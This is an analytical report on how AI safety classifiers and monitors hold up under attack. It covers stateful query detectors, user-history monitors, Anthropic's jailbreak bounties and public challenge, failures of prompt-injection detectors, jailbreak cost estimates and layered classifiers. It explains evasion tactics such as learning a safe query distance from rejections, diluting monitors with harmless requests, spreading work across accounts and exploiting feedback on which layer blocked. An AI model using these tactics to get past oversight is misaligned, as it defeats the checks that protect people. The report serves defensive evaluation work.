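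The laboratories have published little about how well these measures work. AISI says repeated flags would likely get an ordinary OpenAI account banned. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against this particular search, but gives no figures for their effect. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same work, recommends that companies monitor patterns across many requests as well as judging each one, because the search triggers a relatively large number of flags.

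### Recognising a search in progress

A company that monitors many requests can look for attacks without waiting for blocks to accumulate. An attacker searching for an input that evades the classifier tends to send long runs of similar queries, because they keep making small changes to the same text or image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector that looks for such runs. The detector is stateful, meaning that it keeps a record of earlier queries, whereas an ordinary classifier evaluates each input separately.

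Their system uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of 256 numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to images that look alike. The system stores the lists for each account. When a new image arrives, it finds the 50 most similar earlier images and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

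Two well-known attacks on a classifier of small photographs still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. An attacker would need that many accounts, since each detection means losing one. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own system by disguising each query so that it looked unlike the previous ones but kept its label. The best disguise reduced the number of accounts needed to 97, with a success rate of 76%. They also calculated that if the system discards each query after 100 hours, an attacker with one account who waits that long whenever a detection is due would take more than a year to produce a single adversarial image.

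The detector compares queries, so it can't catch an attacker who makes none and relies on transfer from another model. It also doesn't help if extra accounts are easy to get. Chen and colleagues assume that each account takes some effort or expense to create, such as providing a valid credit card or telephone number. *Blacklight* (2020) argued that a persistent attacker could use several accounts, and proposed keeping a single record of all users' queries. Its detector reduces each image to a set of short codes and rejects any query whose codes are too similar to those of an earlier query from any account. No attack succeeded against it in the original tests.

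That record lasted until Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested Blacklight and three other stateful detectors, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They observed that rejections also give an attacker information. An attacker can use the first few to learn how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then keep later queries at least that far apart while still making progress. Attacks had previously succeeded almost 0% of the time against the best of the four defences. With this change, the best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, on several datasets. The defences could ban accounts or reject queries throughout, and Feng and colleagues tried several modifications to strengthen them, but the success rate stayed high.

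Chen and colleagues had considered this kind of leak and calculated that each closed account reveals at most about 5.6 bits about the network that measures similarity. They concluded that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to reconstruct the network, and also suggested delaying bans so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had caused one. The calculation may well be right, but the attacker only needs to learn a safe distance between queries, not reconstruct the network. Nelson and colleagues had made the same point about classifiers, that evading one takes much less knowledge than copying it.

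A detector that looks for attackers' searches is itself a fixed classifier with a threshold, and its decisions also give attackers information. It can still be worth having, because the attacker must get past both classifiers at once. *MalProtect* (2023), a stateful defence for malware detectors, limited a query attack to a peak success rate of about 18%, whereas the same attack beat earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. Blacklight's first results were even better, but they did not hold up against an attack designed for it.

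### Monitoring a user's whole history

Similarity is easier to define for images than for prompts, and an attacker can reword a prompt completely while asking for the same thing. Monitors for language models therefore tend to look for what a user's requests would achieve together. This could also catch people who collect something harmful through separate innocent questions, whom a classifier misses if it judges each exchange on its own.

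*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. It scores a monitor by the probability that it rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on single prompts that each asked for a part of something harmful, and training it on such prompts raised this to 0.76. The paper also tests a monitor that scores all of a user's past prompts, keeps the 30 most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model that is better at reasoning about a collection of prompts, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

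Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless requests would soon push earlier harmful ones out of a short record. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who mixes in enough harmless requests can still greatly increase false alarms in every monitor they tested. A score of 0.86 is also well below what a company would need to close accounts automatically.

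*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a record that harmless requests can't dilute. Experts list the components of known kinds of attack, such as a fake login page or code that sends email. The system keeps a yes-or-no entry per component for each user, and permanently changes it to yes once the user obtains that component in any session. Obtaining the same component again adds nothing. The system flags the account when the user has obtained a set fraction of the components of one attack.

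One weakness of this design is that the record never shrinks, so a web developer who works with login pages, email code and password resets for a year will presumably collect most of the components of a phishing kit without planning to deceive anyone. The design also covers only the attacks the experts thought to list.

Both monitors depend on tracing requests to one person. Brown and colleagues assume that the company can do this, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker doesn't spread work over several accounts. However, Isak and Dressman cite company reports of large malware campaigns that used multiple accounts, sessions or models. They suggest that later systems could also link requests by other signs, such as internet addresses, but they did not test this.

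### What monitoring costs honest users

The formula for repeated tries also applies to honest users. Anthropic's 2026 system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If those flags fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one, so a company can't close accounts at the first flag. It could close them at the tenth instead, because the chance that a given user would collect ten random flags in 1,000 requests is less than one in a billion.

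But false alarms are more common in subjects such as chemistry, so a toxicologist might reach ten flags within a month while most users never get one. Raising the limit to protect such people also gives attackers more attempts, and an attacker has a reasonable chance of passing for one of them. A wrongful ban also does more damage than a wrongly blocked reply, because the user loses the whole service.

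Detectors of similar queries have a version of the same problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera that legitimately sends an image recognition service thousands of nearly identical pictures. Chatbot users who reword a question after a poor answer also behave rather like someone trying to evade a classifier. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved upper limits on how many attacks a large class of these detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a false alarm rate below their 0.1%.

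Monitoring also requires a company to keep information that it might otherwise delete. Chen and colleagues estimated that storage would cost at most 14 cents a month for each user, at 2019 prices. Their method stores short lists of numbers instead of images, because whole images would cost more to store and keeping users' queries for longer than necessary could put their privacy at risk. Text is harder to treat this way, because a monitor that reasons about what a user is trying to do needs the words. Brown and colleagues' monitor needs only 30 prompts per user for its final judgement, but these are the ones most likely to embarrass somebody if they leak. Isak and Dressman's record contains no conversations, but a note that a named customer has acquired most of a phishing kit is also sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

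Companies can make extra accounts harder to open by asking for a telephone number, a payment card or proof of identity. This strengthens every defence that counts attempts, but it means people can no longer ask a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem without identifying themselves. Companies can avoid identity checks by keeping one record across all accounts, but then they judge each user partly by what strangers have asked. If a chemistry teacher sets a question about nerve agents and thirty pupils type it in on the same evening, the shared record will look much like one attacker with thirty accounts.

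## How classifiers on language models have held up under attack

Published tests of classifiers on language models have produced very different results. In Anthropic's tests, hundreds of people spent thousands of hours attacking guarded models and found very few strategies that worked on most of the target questions. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time. The two groups tested different kinds of classifier, gave attackers different feedback and counted success in different ways, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

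### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test on their prototype, which had an input classifier and an output classifier. They had trained both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. They recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The testers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

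The usual figure for the testers' effort, "over 3,000 hours", is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that some participants reported. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

To grade the testers' answers, the researchers had a version of the model without safeguards answer each question. A language model turned those answers into a list of key points, and another scored the testers' answers against the list. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unguarded answers. Testers got more help than a real attacker would. They knew the system's overall design, and for most of the programme they could submit a report, learn which of its answers had passed, and try once more.

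None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because of the delivery fault that let up to 128 tokens through after a flag. Cunningham and colleagues also found software bugs that worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole system, because even a perfect classifier is no use if the software around it fails.

However, the finding of no universal jailbreak depends on a strict definition of one. Nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, which is close to what Anthropic would later call a high-risk vulnerability. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six only by combining several reports. Ten harder or easier questions could also have given a noticeably different result, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest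 question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because an answer could gain points just by being long. They also acknowledge a bias in the other direction, since testers got paid once they reached half the detail of an unguarded answer and had little reason to develop their attacks further. Because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, the test showed that classifiers could make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not that they could do so in a usable product.

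### An automated test and a public one

To test a usable version, Sharma and colleagues trained new input and output classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time only for chemical weapons. Anthropic automatically generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model's own refusals and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The standard for success was lower than in the bounty programme. An answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones, and a final check had to confirm that it addressed the original question.

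Many of the prompts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers were not simply recognising examples they had been trained on. But nobody revised a prompt after the classifiers blocked it. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Anthropic let anyone attack the newer design from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration had eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and participants could see from an automated grader whether an answer contained enough detail to pass. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work.

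Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and adapt the strategy for some of the other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their strategies did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000. It announced the first prizes only on the third day, so participants might have succeeded sooner if prizes had been offered from the start.

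Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader gave quick and reliable feedback, whereas someone who wanted a weapon could test an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and might update the classifiers. The second difference makes the demonstration especially relevant to fixed classifiers. The participants could not change the classifiers or send input directly to the output classifier, and some of them still got past it within a week.

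### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, each tested in its own bounty campaign. The first was a new version of the older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The other three used exchange classifiers. Testers again had programmatic access to the guarded model and tried to find one strategy that would work on eight questions about weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

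In this comparison, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded answer. The last column of the table gives the counts as rates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts alone.

| System | What the classifiers read | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
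|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Prompt and reply separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Single exchange classifier | Reply together with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Reply together with prompt | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Production system: probe, then exchange classifier | The model's activations, then reply together with prompt | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

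Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found these attacks reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the single-exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. No attack from the bounty campaigns did so on either of the last two systems. The campaign against the production system involved about 1,736 hours of work.

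Tests of the older design found no universal jailbreak in the first bounty programme, one in the public demonstration and four in the later campaign. The versions and thresholds differed between tests, so these counts do not measure a decline in robustness. They do suggest that finding no universal jailbreak in an early test is weak evidence that none exist.

### What the ranking can bear

The production system has the lowest rate in the table, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But that rate depends on a single event. Suppose that testers find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate, and let λ be the average number they would find in a campaign of 198,000 queries. The probability of finding one or none is

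e^(−λ) (1 + λ),

which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 5.57. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − e^(−λ),

which falls to 2.5% when λ is about 0.025. These two values are the ends of the 95% confidence interval. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one vulnerability in 8 million queries to one in 36,000. The older design's measured rate, one in about 53,000, is inside that range.

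If the production system were as weak as the older design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the system with two exchange classifiers, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The counts are therefore no good reason to rank the production system above the other two exchange systems.

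The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance 4% to 5% of the time.

Even that calculation implies too much certainty, because the campaigns differed in more than their classifiers. They tested four combinations of classifier and model, with models ranging from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions along with the lists used to grade the answers. It also raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and reduced it for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The extra guidance should have helped testers, but the lower rewards may have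 made them less likely to develop or report an attack that worked on six of the eight questions, even though it would still have counted as high-risk.

A rate per query is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It falls if testers send more queries per hour of thought, even when finding a vulnerability takes them just as long. Cunningham and colleagues chose it because the campaigns varied in size, and they warn that their other measures depend even more on the amount of testing. Their claim that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, has this problem, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

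According to a footnote in the same paper, expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, the one with two exchange classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers in the bounty campaign had found none in 569,000 queries. Those in the production system's campaign also found none, but they made about a third as many queries, so their result is weak evidence of what experts with such tools could do.

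Companies also have to worry about attackers other than bounty testers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards. Some of them could earn far more than $35,000.

### Four detectors that failed

Nasr and colleagues studied a different problem, prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model will read for the user, such as an email or a shared document. A detector reads this material and tries to flag the hidden instructions before the model acts on them. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the instructions and the model carries them out, for example by deleting a file.

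Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, trained as classifiers on mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. Google has not published Model Armor's design. An automated search revised each attack using the detector's score and verdict, with no deliberate limit on computing. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the search had not merely exploited flaws in their automatic scoring.

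They also held an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. On selected test cases covering several kinds of defence, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them succeeded in every case, even with only limited information and feedback.

A stricter threshold would not easily have made these detectors effective, because many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace instructions, and the detectors already raised more false alarms on harmless material than the other defences in the study. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

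### Why the results differ so much

Classifier size is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic trained its own classifiers from versions of Claude, which are much larger than BERT and can follow more complicated text. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at a fixed false positive rate. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. We can't explain every result by size, since nobody outside Google knows how large Model Armor is, and it failed as badly as two of the small detectors.

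Feedback also mattered: the search against the detectors used a score for every attempt. Anthropic's testers saw no classifier scores, although graders gave them useful feedback on answers that got through. But the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition often had little feedback and still succeeded. Hiding the scores would have slowed the search without making those four detectors secure.

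The detectors also had a harder task. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and few harmless texts resemble them closely. But an instruction to delete a file may be an attack or a normal part of someone's job, and the difference may depend on who wrote it and what the user wanted. A detector that reads only the suspicious passage often lacks this information. An output classifier that judges a reply without seeing its prompt has a similar problem, except that the detector is missing the user's intention.

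The studies differ most in how they measure success. Nasr and colleagues report the share of test cases in which the attacker found a working attack. Anthropic reports the share of individual prompts that worked in its automated test, and vulnerabilities per query in its comparison of four systems. In a hypothetical search that sends 1,000 queries for each test case and always finds exactly one working attack, the attack success rate is 100% by Nasr and colleagues' method and 0.1% if each query counts separately. If the older design as a whole is the test case, and success means that anyone ever found a universal jailbreak, the attackers' success rate is also 100%.

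Anthropic's standard for a successful attack was also much more demanding. Testers in its bounty programme needed one strategy that produced long, detailed answers to several difficult questions, so a single partial answer about weapons would have counted as a failure. A prompt injection against the detectors succeeded completely if it made a model take one unwanted action, such as deleting a file, and the attacker could design a new attack for every case.

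The standards suit different problems. Someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon gains little from one answer, but a company is harmed as soon as its assistant deletes one important file. The 90% figure does not show that Anthropic's classifiers fail nine times in ten. Nor can an attacker's chance of success be put at one in 198,000 because 198,000 queries turned up one vulnerability, since attackers learn from their failures and can keep trying.

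The closest thing to a direct comparison is AISI's automated search of February 2026, which beat Anthropic's classifiers without seeing their scores.

### What this says about output classifiers

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers that read text the attacker wrote, whether prompts or hidden instructions. A classifier that reads only replies may be harder to evade, because the attacker controls replies less precisely.

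The older Anthropic design included a fixed output classifier alongside an input classifier, so every genuine success against it had to get past both. Removing the input classifier would only have taken away one check, so it could not have made any of those attacks harder. The universal jailbreak from the public demonstration and the four from the later campaign therefore show that a fixed output classifier can miss detailed harmful answers to every question in a test. They don't show how much easier the attacks would have been without the input classifier.

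Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the queries from the first bounty programme through several versions of the system, which gives some idea of what the output classifier contributed. They counted a query as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version of the system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
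| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the other safeguards had let through. The starting rate is low because many testers, trying to avoid the classifiers, had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. The comparison does not include an output classifier alone, and the queries came from people who were attacking both classifiers. Someone facing only an output classifier would presumably have concentrated on it.

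In the same study, the input classifiers did worse on jailbreak techniques that were missing from their training data, but the output classifiers did better on them. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A technique that makes a prompt look new does not necessarily make the reply look new, so the output classifier may not have faced anything unfamiliar. The unfamiliar techniques also tended to damage the guarded model's answers, which then looked more suspicious.

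The first reason is a real advantage of reading replies. An attacker can ask for the same instructions in many ways, but the output classifier only has to recognize the instructions. The advantage disappears when the attacker also gets the model to disguise its reply. The second reason may also matter less over time, since newer models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken.

### How long safeguards last now

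The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards repeatedly since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known attack worked. It took more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

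According to the same report, its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The safeguards had therefore improved only in that attacks took more work.

Seven hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's bounty testers reported for attacks on all eight questions. The figures may still be consistent, because UK AISI does not name the two systems, uses professional testers and applied a different standard of success. The bounty testers also estimated their own hours. But if professional testers are simply much faster, the time a bounty programme takes to find a vulnerability will overstate the protection against the most skilled attackers.

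The fortyfold figure also comes from one of the best-defended subjects. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, gave the time needed as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that an additional monitoring model may cover only one category of request, and that subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to defend without making the product less useful. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness seemed to depend mostly on how much effort a company put into its safeguards.

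These times are for whole systems, in which a classifier is one of several safeguards. OpenAI has reported more specifically on its monitoring systems, saying that the institute found universal jailbreaks against them using both human testers and automated attacks, and that these jailbreaks were used to measure and improve the systems. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during this work. It had help that an ordinary attacker would not get, including special configurations OpenAI created for the tests.

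*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures robustness in dollars instead of hours. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four deployed models in the summer of 2026. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on the toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

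| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that surviving its test does not guarantee security. The toolkit used common attacks without adapting them to particular defences. FAR.AI says that, for some models, an expert who learned from what worked could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Fable 5 had already failed against a different attack in June 2026, which led the US government to restrict it for several weeks.

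The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one unsophisticated method, and a better one could cost less. Once AISI had developed its search, it took only $330 worth of queries to beat an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI's test is better evidence of the gap between companies' defenses. An attacker who can break one model for $58 has little reason to spend thousands on another, unless only the better-defended model can do what they want.

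The leading companies' own recent reports also describe improvement. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the tasks and passed them to that model. Without those safeguards, Fable 5 scored far higher. This shows that the classifiers catch cybersecurity work when nobody is trying to hide it. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, its most serious category. It had also chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, so some of the robustness came from restricting legitimate users, though the classifiers raised fewer unintended false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

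OpenAI's latest gains come partly from the guarded model itself. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, not how often a classifier would catch the rest. But a model that refuses more often gives an attacker fewer replies to test against the output classifier.

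## Whether combining classifiers helps

Anthropic's 2026 production system decides suspicious cases by the combined score of two classifiers, and OpenAI also runs more than one check on replies. Such designs are meant to let one check catch what another misses. This happens less often when the checks' errors overlap more, and the rate can change once an attacker targets the combination.

### Three ways to combine

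The simplest rule is to block a reply if any classifier flags it. An attack then gets through only if every classifier misses it, but the system also blocks every harmless reply that even one of them flags.

A second method is to average the scores, usually with weights. If two classifiers both score a reply just below the threshold, so does their average, so averaging can't catch an attack that both miss unless the threshold changes too. It helps because the classifiers' random errors partly cancel out. Harmless replies then get less scattered scores, and the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more of them. If k classifiers have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

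σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k).

With ρ = 0.5, two classifiers cut the variance by a quarter and ten cut it by 45%, but no number of classifiers can cut it by more than half.

The third method, a cascade, mainly saves compute. A small classifier checks every reply and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the simplest version, the system blocks a reply only if both classifiers flag it, so an attack gets through if either misses it. Setting a low threshold for flagging in the first classifier reduces that risk.

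Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models that read the exchange. The first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as the second would on all traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than their single exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from a newer, better-optimised second-stage model, which alone cut compute threefold.

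The table shows an invented case in which each of two classifiers misses 4% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless replies. "Half shared" means that half of each classifier's errors are ones the other also makes.

| Rule | Attacks missed, errors independent | Attacks missed, half shared | Harmless replies blocked, errors independent | Harmless replies blocked, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 0.16% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
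| Block only if both flag | 7.84% | 6% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

### What shared misses do to the sum

Under the first rule, the combined miss rate is 4% of 4%, or 0.16%, if the two classifiers' errors are independent. If half of the misses are shared, it is 2%. The second classifier still halves the misses, but a developer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the combined rate by a factor of 12.5.

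Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two classifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, if the classifiers share half of their misses, the correlation between those misses is about 0.48. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the joint miss rate to 0.54%, more than three times the rate for independent misses. When misses are rare, the product of the two miss rates is tiny, so the correlation term makes up most of the joint miss rate.

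With three or more classifiers, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough. Suppose classifiers A, B and C face four attacks in two different situations.

| Attack | Who misses it, first situation | Who misses it, second situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A only | A and C |
| 3 | B only | B and C |
| 4 | C only | Nobody |

In both situations, each of the three classifiers misses two attacks, and each pair shares exactly one miss. But one attack gets past all three classifiers in the first situation, and none does in the second.

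*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 language models in the study failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but some inputs seem to be hard for every model, which is a problem for anyone who combines classifiers.

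### How alike language models are

Many guard models are language models with extra training, so combining them may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even with different companies and architectures, which suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve.

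Buying models from several companies helps only a little. In a comparison of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. On harder questions the gap almost disappeared, at 0.40 and 0.38.

Majority votes do poorly under these conditions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed on a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models, and the vote beat the group's best member in only about 10% of them. Groups whose members shared more errors gained less from voting.

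These results are more discouraging for exams than for safety classifiers. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a vote could not identify which one. A developer who only wants to stop attacks can block whenever any classifier objects. This rule catches everything that at least one classifier catches, but it adds false positives. The exam results are still a reason to expect classifiers to miss some of the same attacks, though none of these studies tested guard models on attacks.

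### When the attacker works on the combination

This arithmetic assumes a given set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker chooses attacks after the developer has chosen the classifiers. A combination of fixed classifiers is also a fixed classifier. If the system blocks an output whenever C₁ or C₂ exceeds the threshold, its score is the larger of the two, so the attacker still has to evade a single fixed classifier. The combination may miss fewer attacks than either classifier alone, but the attacker needs to find only one that it misses.

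He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, whose subtitle is "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong", demonstrated this on image classifiers. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew everything about the defence. The designers of two of these had chosen parts meant to cover each other's weaknesses:

- One compared the classifier's verdicts on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejected the image if they differed too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
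- Another used a general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the possible labels. An attack would have to fool the general classifier and every relevant specialist together.
- He and colleagues put the last one together themselves from three unrelated detectors, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

The attack beat all three. The table gives the average distance between the original and altered images.

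| Combination | Change needed for comparison | Change needed for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and smoothing, on digits | 3.86 (colour reduction alone) | 4.76 |
| Colours and smoothing, on photos | 0.945 (colour reduction alone) | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists, on digits | 1.38 (ordinary network) | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, on photos | 0.11 (no detector) | 0.18 |

The combinations made most attacks somewhat harder, but attackers still needed only small changes to an image, and on photos one combination was easier to beat than the stronger of its two parts alone. In their tests, He and colleagues partly confirmed their suspicion that attacks on one detector also worked on the others. Two of the three detectors were neural networks, and images made to fool one of them fooled the other about half the time. Those images also fooled the third detector, which measured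 how far an image lay from the training data, more than 90% of the time. Images made to fool the third detector fooled the networks only about 20% of the time. The detectors therefore differed somewhat, but the combination still failed because the attacker could search for an image that fooled all three at once.

That attacker could calculate every score, but a chatbot user has to use trial and error, so what a failed try reveals matters a great deal. Suppose each of two layers lets through about one try in 100, independently of the other. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked a try, they can find something that passes one layer, keep it, and vary the rest until it also passes the other. This takes about 100 + 100 = 200 tries. If every failure looks the same, the attacker sees no sign of progress until a single try passes both layers, which happens about once in 100 × 100 = 10,000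 tries.

| Layers | Tries if the attacker knows which layer blocked | Tries if all blocks look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is optimistic for the defender. If the layers share a weakness, whatever beats one will often beat the other, and the total may stay close to 100. But a change that gets past one layer may undo what worked on another, and then even the well-informed attacker needs more than 200.

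*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked a layered system of open models and got fully harmful answers to 71% of a set of dangerous requests. An attack developed on a different system got them for 33%.

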